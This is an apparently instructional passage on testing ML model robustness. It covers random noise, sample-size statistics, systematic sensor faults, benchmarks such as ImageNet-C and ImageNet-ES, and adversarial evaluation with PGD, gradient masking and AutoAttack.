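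A good average can hide a few very unstable inputs. Suppose two road-sign models have the following PR values on 1,000 photographs:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| PR of individual photographs | 0.999 for 990 of them, 0.40 for the other 10 | 0.993 for all 1,000 |
| Average PR | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Share at level 0.99 | 99% | 100% |
| Share at level 0.995 | 99% | 0% |

Model A misclassifies ten signs on 60% of draws each, and these ten cause about 86% of its failures. Its average PR does not show this. The share of signs that reach a required PR does, but the choice of required PR decides which model looks better, so the tester should set it before seeing the results. A plot of all 1,000 PR values avoids the choice. The two measures also differ for real models. For ResNet-18 under weaker uniform noise, Zhang and colleagues report an average PR of 97.6%, but only 89.8% of images reached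 a PR of 0.99. Both figures cover only images that the model classified correctly without noise.

### How many draws a test needs

Suppose the road-sign model fails on 30 of 1,000 noise draws for one photograph. The estimated failure rate p is 3%, and the usual 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.03 ± 0.011

The true rate is therefore probably between 1.9% and 4.1%. When no draw fails, this formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, which is far too narrow, because a model with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of having no failures in 1,000 draws.

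For a run without failures, the tester can instead find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. If the true rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 draws without a failure. If one draw fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim needs about 4,700 draws. The tester has to fix n in advance, because drawing until the bound is low enough overstates the confidence.

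Measuring a low failure rate takes many more draws than showing that it is below a limit. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), a paper on engineering reliability, gives the rule that estimating a failure probability near 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10% takes about 10ʳ⁺² draws, enough to see about 100 failures. A failure rate of 0.1% would therefore take about 100,000 draws to measure.

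These calculations all concern one photograph. More draws on it make the estimate of its PR more precise but provide no information about other signs. If a tester makes 100 draws on each of 30 photographs and sees no failures, up to about 10% of all photographs could still be unstable, because the 3,000 draws cover only 30 photographs. One draw on each of 3,000 randomly chosen photographs, again without failures, would bound the average failure rate at 0.1%.

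For N photographs with C draws each, the uncertainty of the average failure rate has two parts:

variance of the estimate = V/N + W/(N × C)

V is the variance of the true failure rate p between photographs, and W is the average of p(1 − p) across photographs. Extra draws per photograph reduce only the part of the error that comes from W. If 5% of photographs fail on half of all draws and the rest never fail, 100 photographs with 100 draws each give a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. With 10,000 photographs and one draw each, the standard error is 0.16 points for the same number of model runs. Wang and colleagues found that one draw per input was often accurate enough for the average, since neural-network datasets are usually large and a few unstable inputs account for most of the failures.

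However, one draw per photograph is not enough to identify those unstable inputs. To show that one photograph has a PR above 0.99, the tester needs about 300 draws without a failure, or 300,000 draws for 1,000 photographs. This rule can also reject photographs that meet the threshold. For example, a photograph with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 draws.

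### Estimating rare failures

When failures are very rare, plain sampling runs the model almost entirely on inputs that don't cause one. Webb and colleagues reduced the number of runs needed with adaptive multi-level splitting, which reaches rare failures through a series of more common events. The method needs the model's class scores as well as its labels. For each perturbed input, the tester subtracts the score of the original label from the highest score of any other label. The difference, s, is negative while the prediction holds and reaches 0 when it changes. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) still uses this definition of failure, with the true label in place of the original one.

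Webb and colleagues start with, for example, 10,000 ordinary noise draws and keep the 1,000 with the highest s. The lowest s in this group becomes the first level. They copy the surviving draws until there are 10,000 again and move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes s below the level. The copies then approximate fresh draws from the part of the noise distribution where s is above that level. They repeat the procedure, raising the level each time, until it reaches 0.

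Each round that keeps a tenth of the draws multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. After six such rounds, if 30% of the next draws are failures, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁷. Plain sampling would need over 300 million draws to estimate this probability with an error of 10%.

In their first experiment, Webb and colleagues used a small network that predicts from six inputs whether two cars will collide. Exact methods had shown that 172 of 500 specified failures were possible. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed 8 of them, while splitting found them all. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. Plain sampling still takes less computation for common failures, because a single round of splitting can require ten million model runs at the settings they used.

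If splitting has not found a failure by the time its estimate falls below a preset threshold, it stops and reports zero. This is a statistical estimate, not a proof, and Webb and colleagues warn that an attacker could still find failures in a region too small for the method to reach.

Later methods are mostly designed to find the failures with fewer model runs. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists 15 papers on estimating probabilistic robustness and related measures. Their methods include a more efficient variant of splitting and one that guides the random steps with the model's gradients, which show how small input changes affect its scores.

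Importance sampling, an older alternative, draws from a substitute distribution that produces more failures, then weights the draws to correct for this. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) gives the weight as a draw's probability density under the real distribution divided by its density under the substitute. A failure that is 100 times as likely under the substitute therefore counts as one hundredth of a failure. Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling for neural networks because it works poorly with many inputs. It can also miss failures when they lie in several separate regions. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) addresses this problem. If the substitute distribution covers only one of two regions, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error may not be visible in the results.

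### Robustness curves

Comparing models at a single noise scale can be misleading, because one model may do better under weak noise and another under strong noise. A robustness curve shows the results across a range of scales. The tester can reuse one set of random draws at every scale, multiplied by that scale's standard deviation, so that chance differences between draws do not make the curve jagged.

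Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, drew such curves for networks that predict numbers. They measured the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between predictions and true values. Their noise scale σ is a multiple of each input's standard deviation in the data. For each σ from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, they estimated:

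θ(σ) = smallest θ such that Pr( MSE under noise ≤ θ ) ≥ 0.95

The MSE on the whole dataset stays at or below θ in 95% of noisy runs. The curve plots θ divided by the MSE without noise, so a height of 2 means θ is twice that MSE.

One network predicted US cancer mortality from the calendar year, and its error doubled at σ = 0.055, which corresponds to noise of about half a year in the date. The other predicted flu vaccination rates in 31 countries from a single index number, and its error doubled at σ = 0.073. Each dataset had only 31 records, and Levene and Harris tested the networks on their training data. This probably made the error without noise too low and the relative increase too large. They describe the two datasets as a proof of concept, and the results do not show how sensitive regression networks are in general.

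They then fitted an S-shaped growth curve, the Gompertz function, to each robustness curve:

height = d + (a − d) × exp(−exp(−b(σ − c)))

Here d and a are the lower and upper limits, b controls the steepness, and c is the point of fastest growth. Levene and Harris also marked the "knee", where the curve bends most sharply before c, as a possible limit on acceptable noise. This worked badly for the regression networks. At the knee, the cancer network's error was 17.6 times its original value, so they recommend the doubling point instead.

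The robustness index compares the fitted curves after removing a and d, which also removes all information about how large the error becomes. The cancer network ranks first of five, although its error doubled at σ = 0.055. A heart-disease classifier, tested with a similar error measure, ranks fourth, although its error had not quite doubled at σ = 1. The index therefore describes when the error grows relative to its own final level, and a tester who cares about the size of the error needs the original curves.

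### Noise in tables

Many models take tables as input, with one record per row and columns such as age, income or marital status. Adding noise to each column independently can create impossible records, such as a day marked as both a Sunday and a working day for a business that closes on Sundays. Failures on such records are weak evidence of how the model will perform in use.

*Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations* (2024), by Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and their colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo, treats numerical and categorical columns separately. It adds Gaussian noise to numerical columns with the same correlations as the data, so two columns that usually rise together tend to change in the same direction. It moves values outside the observed range back to the nearest limit and rounds whole-number columns. Rounding cancels changes smaller than 0.5.

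For categorical features, the method allows only combinations of values that occur in the training data. It also limits how far a record can move, measuring the distance between two categories by the difference in their average outcomes. In data on Taiwanese credit-card customers, the default rate was 23.5% for customers with a university education, 25.6% for those with a high-school education and 19.7% for those with a graduate degree, so "university" is closer to "high school" than to "graduate school". The measure is crude because two groups with the same default rate can be very different in other ways.

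Prakash R and colleagues compared a linear model, a boosted-tree model and a neural network on these data. Correlated noise changed the predictions 12% to 17% more than independent noise of the same scale. The customers' monthly bills were strongly correlated, and independent changes to them partly cancelled out. The models ranked the same under both kinds of noise, with the tree model the least stable. When categories changed as well, the neural network was the least stable because it relied on them more.

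Noise with the same correlations as the data keeps records plausible, but real errors may be correlated differently. A customer's bills for May and June are usually similar, yet a typing error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. A tester imitating recording errors should therefore give the noise the same correlations as those errors, then check for impossible records. For categories, Scher and Trügler suggest a table of the probabilities that one category changes into another. A tester could estimate these probabilities by comparing records with verified originals.

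The more recent work by Levene and Harris follows part of the 2024 method. They round whole-number columns and leave categories unchanged, which avoids contradictory categories. But they scale the noise for each numerical column separately, without matching correlations, so the noise can still produce implausible combinations of numbers.

### Why distance to the nearest counterfactual is not enough

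Some researchers have proposed a general measure of a prediction's robustness called the margin, which is the distance to the nearest input with a different label (a counterfactual). Scher and Trügler argue that the margin does not measure robustness to naturally occurring changes, because it describes only one direction. Noise can push an input in any direction, so the probability that the label changes depends on the whole decision boundary around the input and on the distribution of the noise.

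A model with two input readings illustrates the argument. Suppose each reading has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1:

| Position of the input | Margin | Probability that the label stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Near one straight boundary | 1.0 | 84% |
| Inside a corner, equally far from both sides | 1.0 | 71% |
| Slightly closer to one straight boundary | 0.9 | 82% |

The first two inputs have the same margin, but noise can push the second across either side of the corner. The third has the smallest margin but is more stable than the second, so ranking predictions by margin would wrongly rank the second as more stable than the third.

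The direction of the noise matters even for a straight boundary. At a margin of 1, the label stays the same 69% of the time if the noise has a standard deviation of 2 across the boundary, and 98% of the time if that standard deviation is 0.5. Scher and Trügler considered correcting for this by using the probability density of the noise at the nearest counterfactual, but that would still give the first two inputs in the table the same score. The margin alone is enough in special cases, such as a straight boundary with equal noise in all directions.

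Scher and Trügler also compared the two measures on trained models, with 10,000 noise draws per input for the iris and ionosphere data. The two rankings of individual predictions partly differed. In a more realistic test, a neural network used ten weather variables to predict whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria would fall below 10 kilometres. They used the weather dataset's ten alternative estimates for each hour to calculate a separate noise distribution for every prediction. Many predictions were almost certain to stay the same under this noise, and none had less than a 50% probability of doing so, which the margins alone could not have shown.

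Random sampling can estimate a failure probability under a known distribution even when inputs have many dimensions, because the number of dimensions does not appear in the interval formulas. A run of 3,000 draws without a failure gives the same upper bound for ten weather variables as for 3,072 pixel values. Webb and colleagues used plain sampling successfully on images of that size when failures were not too rare. Scher and Trügler consider their sampling method unsuitable for inputs with many dimensions, because exploring the whole region around an input would take too many draws. This is true for finding every region where the label changes, but too pessimistic for estimating a failure probability.

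Noise becomes harder to specify as the number of input variables grows. Describing all the variances and correlations takes 55 numbers for ten variables and about 4.7 million for 3,072. Scher and Trügler suggest reducing the problem to the few directions in which the data vary most, but note that this would leave out most of the independent noise in individual pixels.

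## Testing against systematic changes

A systematic-change test measures how a model responds when the same fault, such as a miscalibrated camera or an unfocused lens, affects every input. The procedure has six steps:

1. List the consistent faults that the system can meet, such as an offset, a gain error, drift, blur, compression, a change in lighting or a missing channel.
2. Write each fault as a transformation with a severity setting.
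3. Take the range of severities from calibration or field records.
4. Change one setting at a time, from no fault to slightly beyond the recorded range, and run the model on all test inputs at each step.
5. Check that the true answer stays the same and that the altered input still contains enough evidence for it.
6. Report the errors at each severity, separately for each class and each direction.

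### Writing a fault as a transformation

In the table, x is a single number in the input, such as a pixel value or a sensor reading. A channel is the set of readings from one sensor.

| Fault | Transformation | Severity s |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | x + s | size of the offset, positive or negative |
| Gain error | x × (1 + s) | error as a share of the reading |
| Linear drift | x + s × t/T | offset reached at the end of a period T |
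| Blur | mix each pixel with its neighbours | width of the blur in pixels |
| Compression | save the picture as a JPEG file | JPEG quality setting |
| Lighting | x × s, up to a maximum of 255 | brightness factor |
| Missing channel | replace all readings from one sensor with a constant | none, since the fault is either present or absent |

Stating the transformation and its settings lets other people repeat the test. Benedick, Robert and Le Traon (2021), in *A Systematic Approach for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models in Industrial Settings*, reviewed 14 studies of models that classify imperfect time series. Only three generated the faults artificially. Most of the others used data that already contained noise or gaps, or gave too little detail to reproduce the faults.

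In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) wrote ten sensor faults as formulas with a severity between 0 and 1. They tested models that estimate a hard-to-measure quantity, such as tyre temperature, from other sensors. They rescaled each channel to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that they could use one severity scale across nine datasets. Their offsets are always positive and reach 3 standard deviations at full severity. That limit comes from a common rule for spotting anomalies, not from the records of any particular sensor.

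The tester can use an instrument's records to choose a relevant range of offsets. If a thermometer's certificate allows an error of 0.3 degrees, and service records show up to 0.2 degrees of drift between calibrations, the tester can test offsets from −0.5 to +0.5 degrees. Testing somewhat larger offsets in both directions shows how close the model is to failing.

Testers should apply gain errors to the original readings, because applying them after rescaling can distort their effect. Suppose a thermometer's readings average 300 kelvin, with a standard deviation of 5 kelvin. A gain error of 2% raises the average by 6 kelvin, or 1.2 standard deviations. If the tester instead multiplies readings already rescaled to average 0 by 1.02, the average stays at 0 and most of the error is lost.

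The right formula for drift depends on how much time one input covers. If a sensor drifts over several months and the model reads a few seconds of data at a time, each input contains a nearly constant offset. The drift formula in the table is useful when the error grows noticeably within a single input.

The same transformation can represent a fault in the instrument or a real change in the world, and the correct prediction may depend on which it is. If a thermometer reads 2 degrees high, the machine is no hotter and the correct prediction stays the same, but if the machine warms by 2 degrees, the correct prediction may change. For blur and compression, the tester should check that people can still read the altered pictures.

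### Why an offset needs its own test

Averaging n readings divides the standard deviation σ of independent random noise by √n, but it leaves a constant offset b untouched:

typical error of the average = √(b² + σ²/n)

With σ = 2 and b = 0.5, the typical error is 2.06 for one reading, 0.71 for 16 readings and 0.54 for 100. More readings cannot bring it below 0.5, because averaging reduces the random noise but not the offset. For the same reason, a model that relies on the average of many pixels can do well in a random-noise test and still fail under an offset much smaller than that noise.

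An offset also pushes readings in one direction, so the errors can be one-sided. For example, suppose a classifier predicts "overheating" when a machine's temperature reaches 50 degrees, and makes no errors when the thermometer is accurate. The test set has 900 normal machines and 100 overheating ones, with 40 machines in each half-degree near the threshold. If the thermometer reads 0.5 degrees high, the classifier raises false alarms for all 40 machines between 49.5 and 50 degrees.

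| Fault | False alarms (of 900 normal machines) | Missed cases (of 100 overheating machines) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer reads 0.5 high | 40 | 0 |
| Thermometer reads 0.5 low | 0 | 40 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.5 | about 16 | about 16 |
| The same noise, average of 16 readings | about 4 | about 4 |

Averaging 16 readings would not change the counts for either offset. Accuracy is 96% whether the thermometer reads high or low, but when it reads low, the classifier misses 40% of the overheating machines. A tester who reports only accuracy, or who tries only positive offsets, will not see this. For models that predict numbers, the average signed error similarly shows whether an offset shifts predictions up or down.

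Brandt and colleagues also found that offsets increased error more than noise did, on average. At each severity, they set the offset equal to the standard deviation of the noise. Across nine models and nine datasets, the average error was 1.81 times its original value under offsets and 1.55 times under noise. Seven of the nine models did worse under offsets. A sensor stuck at one value increased error the most, to 1.92 times its original value, and a mild form of clipping increased it the least, to 1.07 times.

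### Sensor faults in a heat-exchanger model

*Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* (Kobayashi, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tests one neural network under three kinds of sensor fault. The network estimates the pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 points inside a simulated heat exchanger. It takes 102 inputs, which are the heat supplied at 100 points along a wall and the temperature and speed of the incoming fluid. Each estimate is the average of 20 runs with random parts of the network switched off.

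They applied these faults to 310 test cases:

- **Uniform drift:** they added the same offset to all 102 inputs, in steps of 0.02 up to 0.10, which they describe as 10% of the normalised input range.
- **Correlated noise:** each noise value was 0.8 times the previous one plus a new random draw with a standard deviation of 0.1. They averaged ten repetitions.
- **Missing channels:** they set a random 10% of the inputs to zero in each case.

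The table shows the percentage change in error relative to the same model without a fault.

| Fault | Pressure | Velocity u_x | Velocity u_y | Velocity u_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform offset of 0.10 | +11.36% | −0.35% | +1.75% | +0.48% |
| Correlated noise | +2.28% | +0.25% | +0.48% | +0.24% |
| 10% of channels missing | +13.02% | +1.18% | +0.67% | +0.35% |

The correlated noise had a typical size of about 0.17, larger than the biggest offset, yet it raised the pressure error much less. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raised the pressure error by only 5.71%. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the result to the physics, in which pressure at any point depends on all the inputs, so an error shared by all of them does not average out. The comparison applies only to the version that averages 20 runs. With a single run per estimate, independent noise raised the pressure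 error by 42.86%, and Kobayashi and colleagues report no offset results for that version.

The increases are also relative to a small starting error. The model's pressure estimates were off by about 0.8% without a fault, so an 11% increase raises the error to roughly 0.9%. Kobayashi and colleagues avoid calling the model "operationally robust" because nobody has set a tolerance for this use.

The error in one velocity component, u_x, fell by 0.35% under the offset. This is about three times the ±0.11% variation that the researchers saw from random switching alone, and they say they cannot explain it. An offset can reduce error when the predictions were already wrong in the opposite direction, but they did not report the signed errors that would help to check this. They also tested only positive offsets. Their summary lists only the worst result for each component, which is +0.03% for u_x,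 so the fall is visible only in the full sweep.

### How ImageNet-C is built

Tests that apply many types of fault at several severities mostly follow the design of ImageNet-C (2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich built it by applying 15 main types of corruption, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This produced 75 altered versions of each photograph.

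| Category | Types of corruption |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Hendrycks and Dietterich added one extra corruption type to each category of ImageNet-C for further experiments, and asked developers not to train models on the corrupted images. Researchers also use ImageNet-C as an out-of-distribution test, although whether it is one depends on the model's training data.

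The four categories describe where a corruption comes from, and they mix random with systematic changes. All three types of noise are random. Defocus blur, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression apply the same rule to every image at a given severity. Snow and fog combine a fixed severity with a random pattern. Even the noisy images contain a small systematic change, because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEG files. The average over all 15 types therefore cannot show how a model handles systematic change, so a tester who wants to measure this should report the relevant types separately.

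Severity levels are also not comparable across types of change. Level 3 fog and level 3 brightness share no common unit, and fog often hides an object more than a brightness change does. A model that withstands brightness changes up to level 4 but fog only up to level 2 is therefore not necessarily worse at handling fog in practice. Physical settings, such as a blur width in pixels, are easier than severity levels to compare with the range in a camera's records.

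The overall score also depends on the choice of corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but their benchmark weights all 15 types equally. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that some corruptions overlap, meaning that models that resist one tend to resist the other. For example, if the three types of noise overlap, the average counts much the same ability three times.

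### Photographs under controlled lighting and camera settings

Software corruptions only imitate what happens in a camera. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a physical alternative in which a camera photographs ImageNet pictures on a screen, with the room lights on or off. A screen gives off its own light, so *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse, which uses objects that do not emit light. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), these are printed pictures, which allow a more realistic test of room lighting.

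The test set for ImageNet-ES Diverse starts from 1,000 pictures and uses six lighting conditions. In each condition, the camera photographs every print with all 27 combinations of these settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| ISO (sensitivity) | 250, 2000, 16000 |
| Shutter speed | 1/4, 1/60, 1/1000 of a second |
| Aperture | f/5.0, f/9.0, f/16 |

Five more photographs use automatic exposure, bringing the total to 6 × 32 × 1,000 = 192,000. Because the design includes every combination of settings, a tester can change one setting while keeping the other two and the lighting fixed. By the usual exposure rules, the brightest combination gives more than 160,000 times the exposure of the darkest, so some photographs are bound to be almost black or almost white.

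Wei and colleagues ran their 44 classifiers on both collections and grouped the conditions by average accuracy. They called a condition mild if accuracy was at least 40%, severe if it was between 20% and 40%, and extreme if it was below 20%. The classifiers can therefore mislabel more than half of the pictures on average even under a "mild" condition.

They also tested whether software corruptions could predict which pictures would fail in the physical test. For each picture that a model classified correctly, they averaged the probability of the true class over 18 synthetic conditions. Photographing only the 20% of pictures with the lowest averages would have found 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions. Choosing the 20% by the model's confidence on the clean picture would have found 58% and 36%. Synthetic tests are therefore useful for deciding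 what to photograph first, but they miss too many failures to replace the physical test.

Physical tests can introduce changes other than the one being tested. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) re-examined ImageNet-ES Diverse with four set-ups that differed in print size and camera zoom, and found that the set-up itself was an important factor in the results. Comparing a photograph of a print with the original digital file mixes the effect of the lighting with the effects of printing and framing, so a better baseline is a photograph taken with the same set-up under normal lighting.

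### How a sweep can miss a failure

A severity sweep can be too coarse to show where a model fails. Brandt and colleagues increased severity in steps of 0.05 and recorded when a model first became no better than always predicting the training average. In 19 of the 81 model-dataset combinations, at least one fault caused this at the first step. For an offset, that step is only 0.15 standard deviations, and the model may fail well before it, so the tester needs smaller steps near zero. Smaller steps would not help with a stuck sensor, because in their formula the channel is already stuck at its average reading when the severity is 0.

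Errors do not always grow with severity. Suppose a classifier warns of dangerous vibration between 10 and 12 hertz, and a machine vibrates at a safe 9.5 hertz. An offset of 1 hertz moves the reading to 10.5 and causes a false alarm, but an offset of 3 hertz moves it to 12.5, and the prediction is correct again. A tester who checks only the largest offset would miss the failure. A small drop in error as the offset grows can also be due to chance. In the heat-exchanger study, the error for u_z rose by 0.52% at an offset of 0.08 and by 0.48% at 0.10, a difference well within the random variation between runs.

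Preprocessing can cancel a fault before it reaches the model. If the software subtracts each picture's average brightness, a uniform offset disappears, except where pixels have already reached 0 or 255. The complete system then passes the test, but the same model may fail in a product without this step. A camera with automatic exposure can also compensate for dim light, but a test that darkens finished pictures does not reproduce this. The tester should introduce each fault at the point where it occurs in the real system and run all the later steps as usual.

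Repairing faulty data can also reduce the measured effect of a fault. Benedick and colleagues removed readings from time series and then filled the gaps, because a real controller would probably do so. They noted that this could limit the effect they measured. Brandt and colleagues examined a system that detects a faulty sensor and replaces its readings with their training average. With this repair, the average error of a model trained with randomly missing channels rose to only 1.03 times its original value, compared with 1.72 times for the same type of model without that training. These figures assume that the system detects every fault, so a tester should also measure the error when it misses one.

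Testing faults one at a time can miss failures that occur only when two faults combine, a limitation that Brandt and colleagues acknowledge in their benchmark. For example, suppose a model relies on the difference between two thermometer readings and tolerates an error of up to 1.5 degrees in that difference. It passes when only one thermometer is off by 1 degree. If one reads 1 degree high and the other 1 degree low, the difference is off by 2 degrees and the model fails. Adding the same offset to every input would also miss this failure, because the errors cancel.

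## Testing against adversarial changes

An adversarial test searches, separately for each input, for a permitted change that makes the model err. Before the search starts, the tester has to describe the attacker. This description, the threat model, has four parts:

- the goal, which may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular label (a targeted attack), such as "speed limit 120" on a 50 sign
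- the attacker's knowledge, from full access to the model's internal numbers (white-box) to seeing only its class scores or labels (black-box)
- the permitted changes, usually all those within a budget ε that leave valid pixel values
- the number of tries, such as 5,000 queries to the model for each photograph

A test result holds only for the threat model used in the test, because attackers differ in what they can do. Somebody who can send ten photographs to an online service is a weaker attacker than somebody who has downloaded the model. Published tests mostly give the attacker full access to the model. If no damaging change exists within the test's limits on changes, attackers who know less about the model cannot find one either.

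### Following the gradient

The predicted label is a poor guide for the search, because it gives no sign of how close it is to changing. Attacks therefore maximise a loss, a number that rises as the model gets closer to an error. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the problem in essentially this form:

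maximise loss(x + δ, y) over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ a valid image

One suitable loss is the score difference from multi-level splitting: the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the true label.

A picture with only two pixels, of brightness 100 and 60, shows how the search works. Suppose the "give way" score is always 0 and the model computes the "stop" score as:

stop score = 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 25 = 300 − 240 − 25 = 35

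The picture shows a stop sign, so the loss is −35. Its gradient is (−3, +4), which means that raising x₁ by one unit lowers the loss by 3 and raising x₂ by one unit increases it by 4. With an L∞ budget of 6, the attacker's best choice is to lower x₁ by 6 and raise x₂ by 6:

stop score = 3 × 94 − 4 × 66 − 25 = −7

The label changes to "give way". Researchers call this single step the fast gradient sign method because it uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient. With an L2 budget, the attacker moves along the gradient itself. A budget of 8 allows a change of (−4.8, +6.4), which gives a score of −5.

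One step finds the worst change here because the classifier is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere. In a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, and a single long step can go in the wrong direction for most of its length. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead and computes a new gradient before each one:

next x = P( x + η × sign(gradient of the loss at x) )

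Here η is the step size, and P, the projection, brings the input back within the budget after each step. With steps of 4 and an L∞ budget of 6, the attack on the two-pixel picture runs as follows:

| Step | Pixels after the move | Pixels after projection | Stop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 100, 60 | 35 |
| 1 | 96, 64 | 96, 64 | 7 |
| 2 | 92, 68 | 94, 66 | −7 |

The second move changes both pixels by 8, so the projection cuts each change to 6. For an L2 budget, the projection shortens the whole change without altering its direction. A change of (−6, +8) has length 10, so a budget of 5 reduces it to (−3, +4). Testers often run PGD several times, each from a different random point within the budget.

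For the two-pixel classifier, the tester can also calculate the true answer. An L∞ change of size ε lowers the score by at most 7ε, so no attack with a budget below 5 can succeed. Large neural networks have no such simple formula, so the tester has to rely on the search.

### Why a failed attack proves little

An adversarial test usually measures robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Inputs that the model misclassified before the attack count as failures. A bad step size or an unsuitable loss can make the search for an adversarial change fail even when one exists, so the measured robust accuracy may be too high.

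Early published figures for robust accuracy were often too high. Croce and Hein retested 49 models from papers that proposed defences, and for all but one they found a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradient gives an attack no useful direction even though damaging changes exist. The two-pixel classifier can show this. Many attacks use the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the model's probability for the true label. With scores of 35 and 0, softmax gives p = 1/(1 + e⁻³⁵), which differs from 1 by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Single-precision arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0. PGD then never leaves its starting point, and the tester records the picture as robust although a change of 6 units would fool the model. Dividing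 both scores by 10 leaves every predicted label unchanged but lowers p to 0.97, so the attack works again.

Croce and Hein found the same effect in a published classifier for CIFAR-10. Its gradient was zero in almost every coordinate, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD much more effective. An attack using cross-entropy left its robust accuracy at 79.67%, almost the same as its clean accuracy of 81.30%. A combination of four attacks reduced its robust accuracy to 40.22%.

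Several signs point to masking:

- A black-box attack does better than a gradient attack, although it has less information. For one CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 89.48% under a gradient attack with cross-entropy and 35.82% under a black-box attack. The true figure was 0%.
- Robust accuracy stays high however long the attack runs or however strong it becomes. More steps alone are weak evidence, because PGD with a fixed step size often stops making progress after a few steps.
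- Robust accuracy stays high at huge budgets. With an L∞ budget of 128 brightness units, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey. A model that has ten equally common classes to choose from can then be right on at most 10% of pictures.
- Random noise within the budget causes more errors than the attack.

The result is more credible when none of these signs appears. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, a 2026 paper on a fast training method, reports that the two gradient attacks found every failure that a set of four attacks found, and treats this as consistent with an absence of masking. All four attacks could still have missed the same damaging changes.

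The best response to suspected masking is to adapt the attack to the defence. If the model rounds its inputs, which destroys the gradient, the tester can compute the gradient using a smooth approximation of the rounding, a method called backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the model behaves randomly, the tester can average the gradient over many runs. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step and reduced one randomised defence's accuracy under attack from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. The tester can also attack a surrogate, a similar model with usable gradients, and try the resulting images on the target. According to *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024), such transferred attacks easily break defences that depend on masking.

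### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adapted attacks take time and skill, so Croce and Hein also built a standard set, AutoAttack, that needs no tuning. It combines four attacks:

| Attack | Access to the model | Method |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | gradients | 100 PGD steps with the cross-entropy loss |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | gradients | 100 PGD steps toward each of nine wrong labels, with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores |
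| Targeted FAB | gradients | a search for the smallest change that produces each of nine wrong labels |
| Square Attack | class scores only | up to 5,000 queries with random changes, keeping those that help |

APGD, or Auto-PGD, adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε to explore the permitted region and measures progress at preset iterations. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the highest loss found has stopped increasing, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

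The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids the scaling problem in the two-pixel example. It takes the gap between the true label's score and the best wrong one, divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and negates the result. With scores of 12 for the true label and 10 and 2 for the others, the loss is −2/10 = −0.2. Multiplying all the scores by ten gives the same loss, −20/100 = −0.2. The targeted version uses a slightly different divisor.

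An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The attacks succeed on different images, so together they can leave a lower robust accuracy than the best single attack. On one CIFAR-10 model, the best single attack left 31.19% robust accuracy and the four together left 29.35%. Targeted APGD-DLR was the most reliable of the four, always within 12 percentage points of the best single attack. Each of the others was at least 59 points behind on at least one model.

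Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it finds every adversarial example. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing with accompanying software, cites a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, fixes the dataset, norm, budget and attack so that results from different groups are comparable. It accepts only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output on every run, and don't run their own optimisation during prediction. Croce and colleagues think defences that break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder. They also invite adapted attacks and list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

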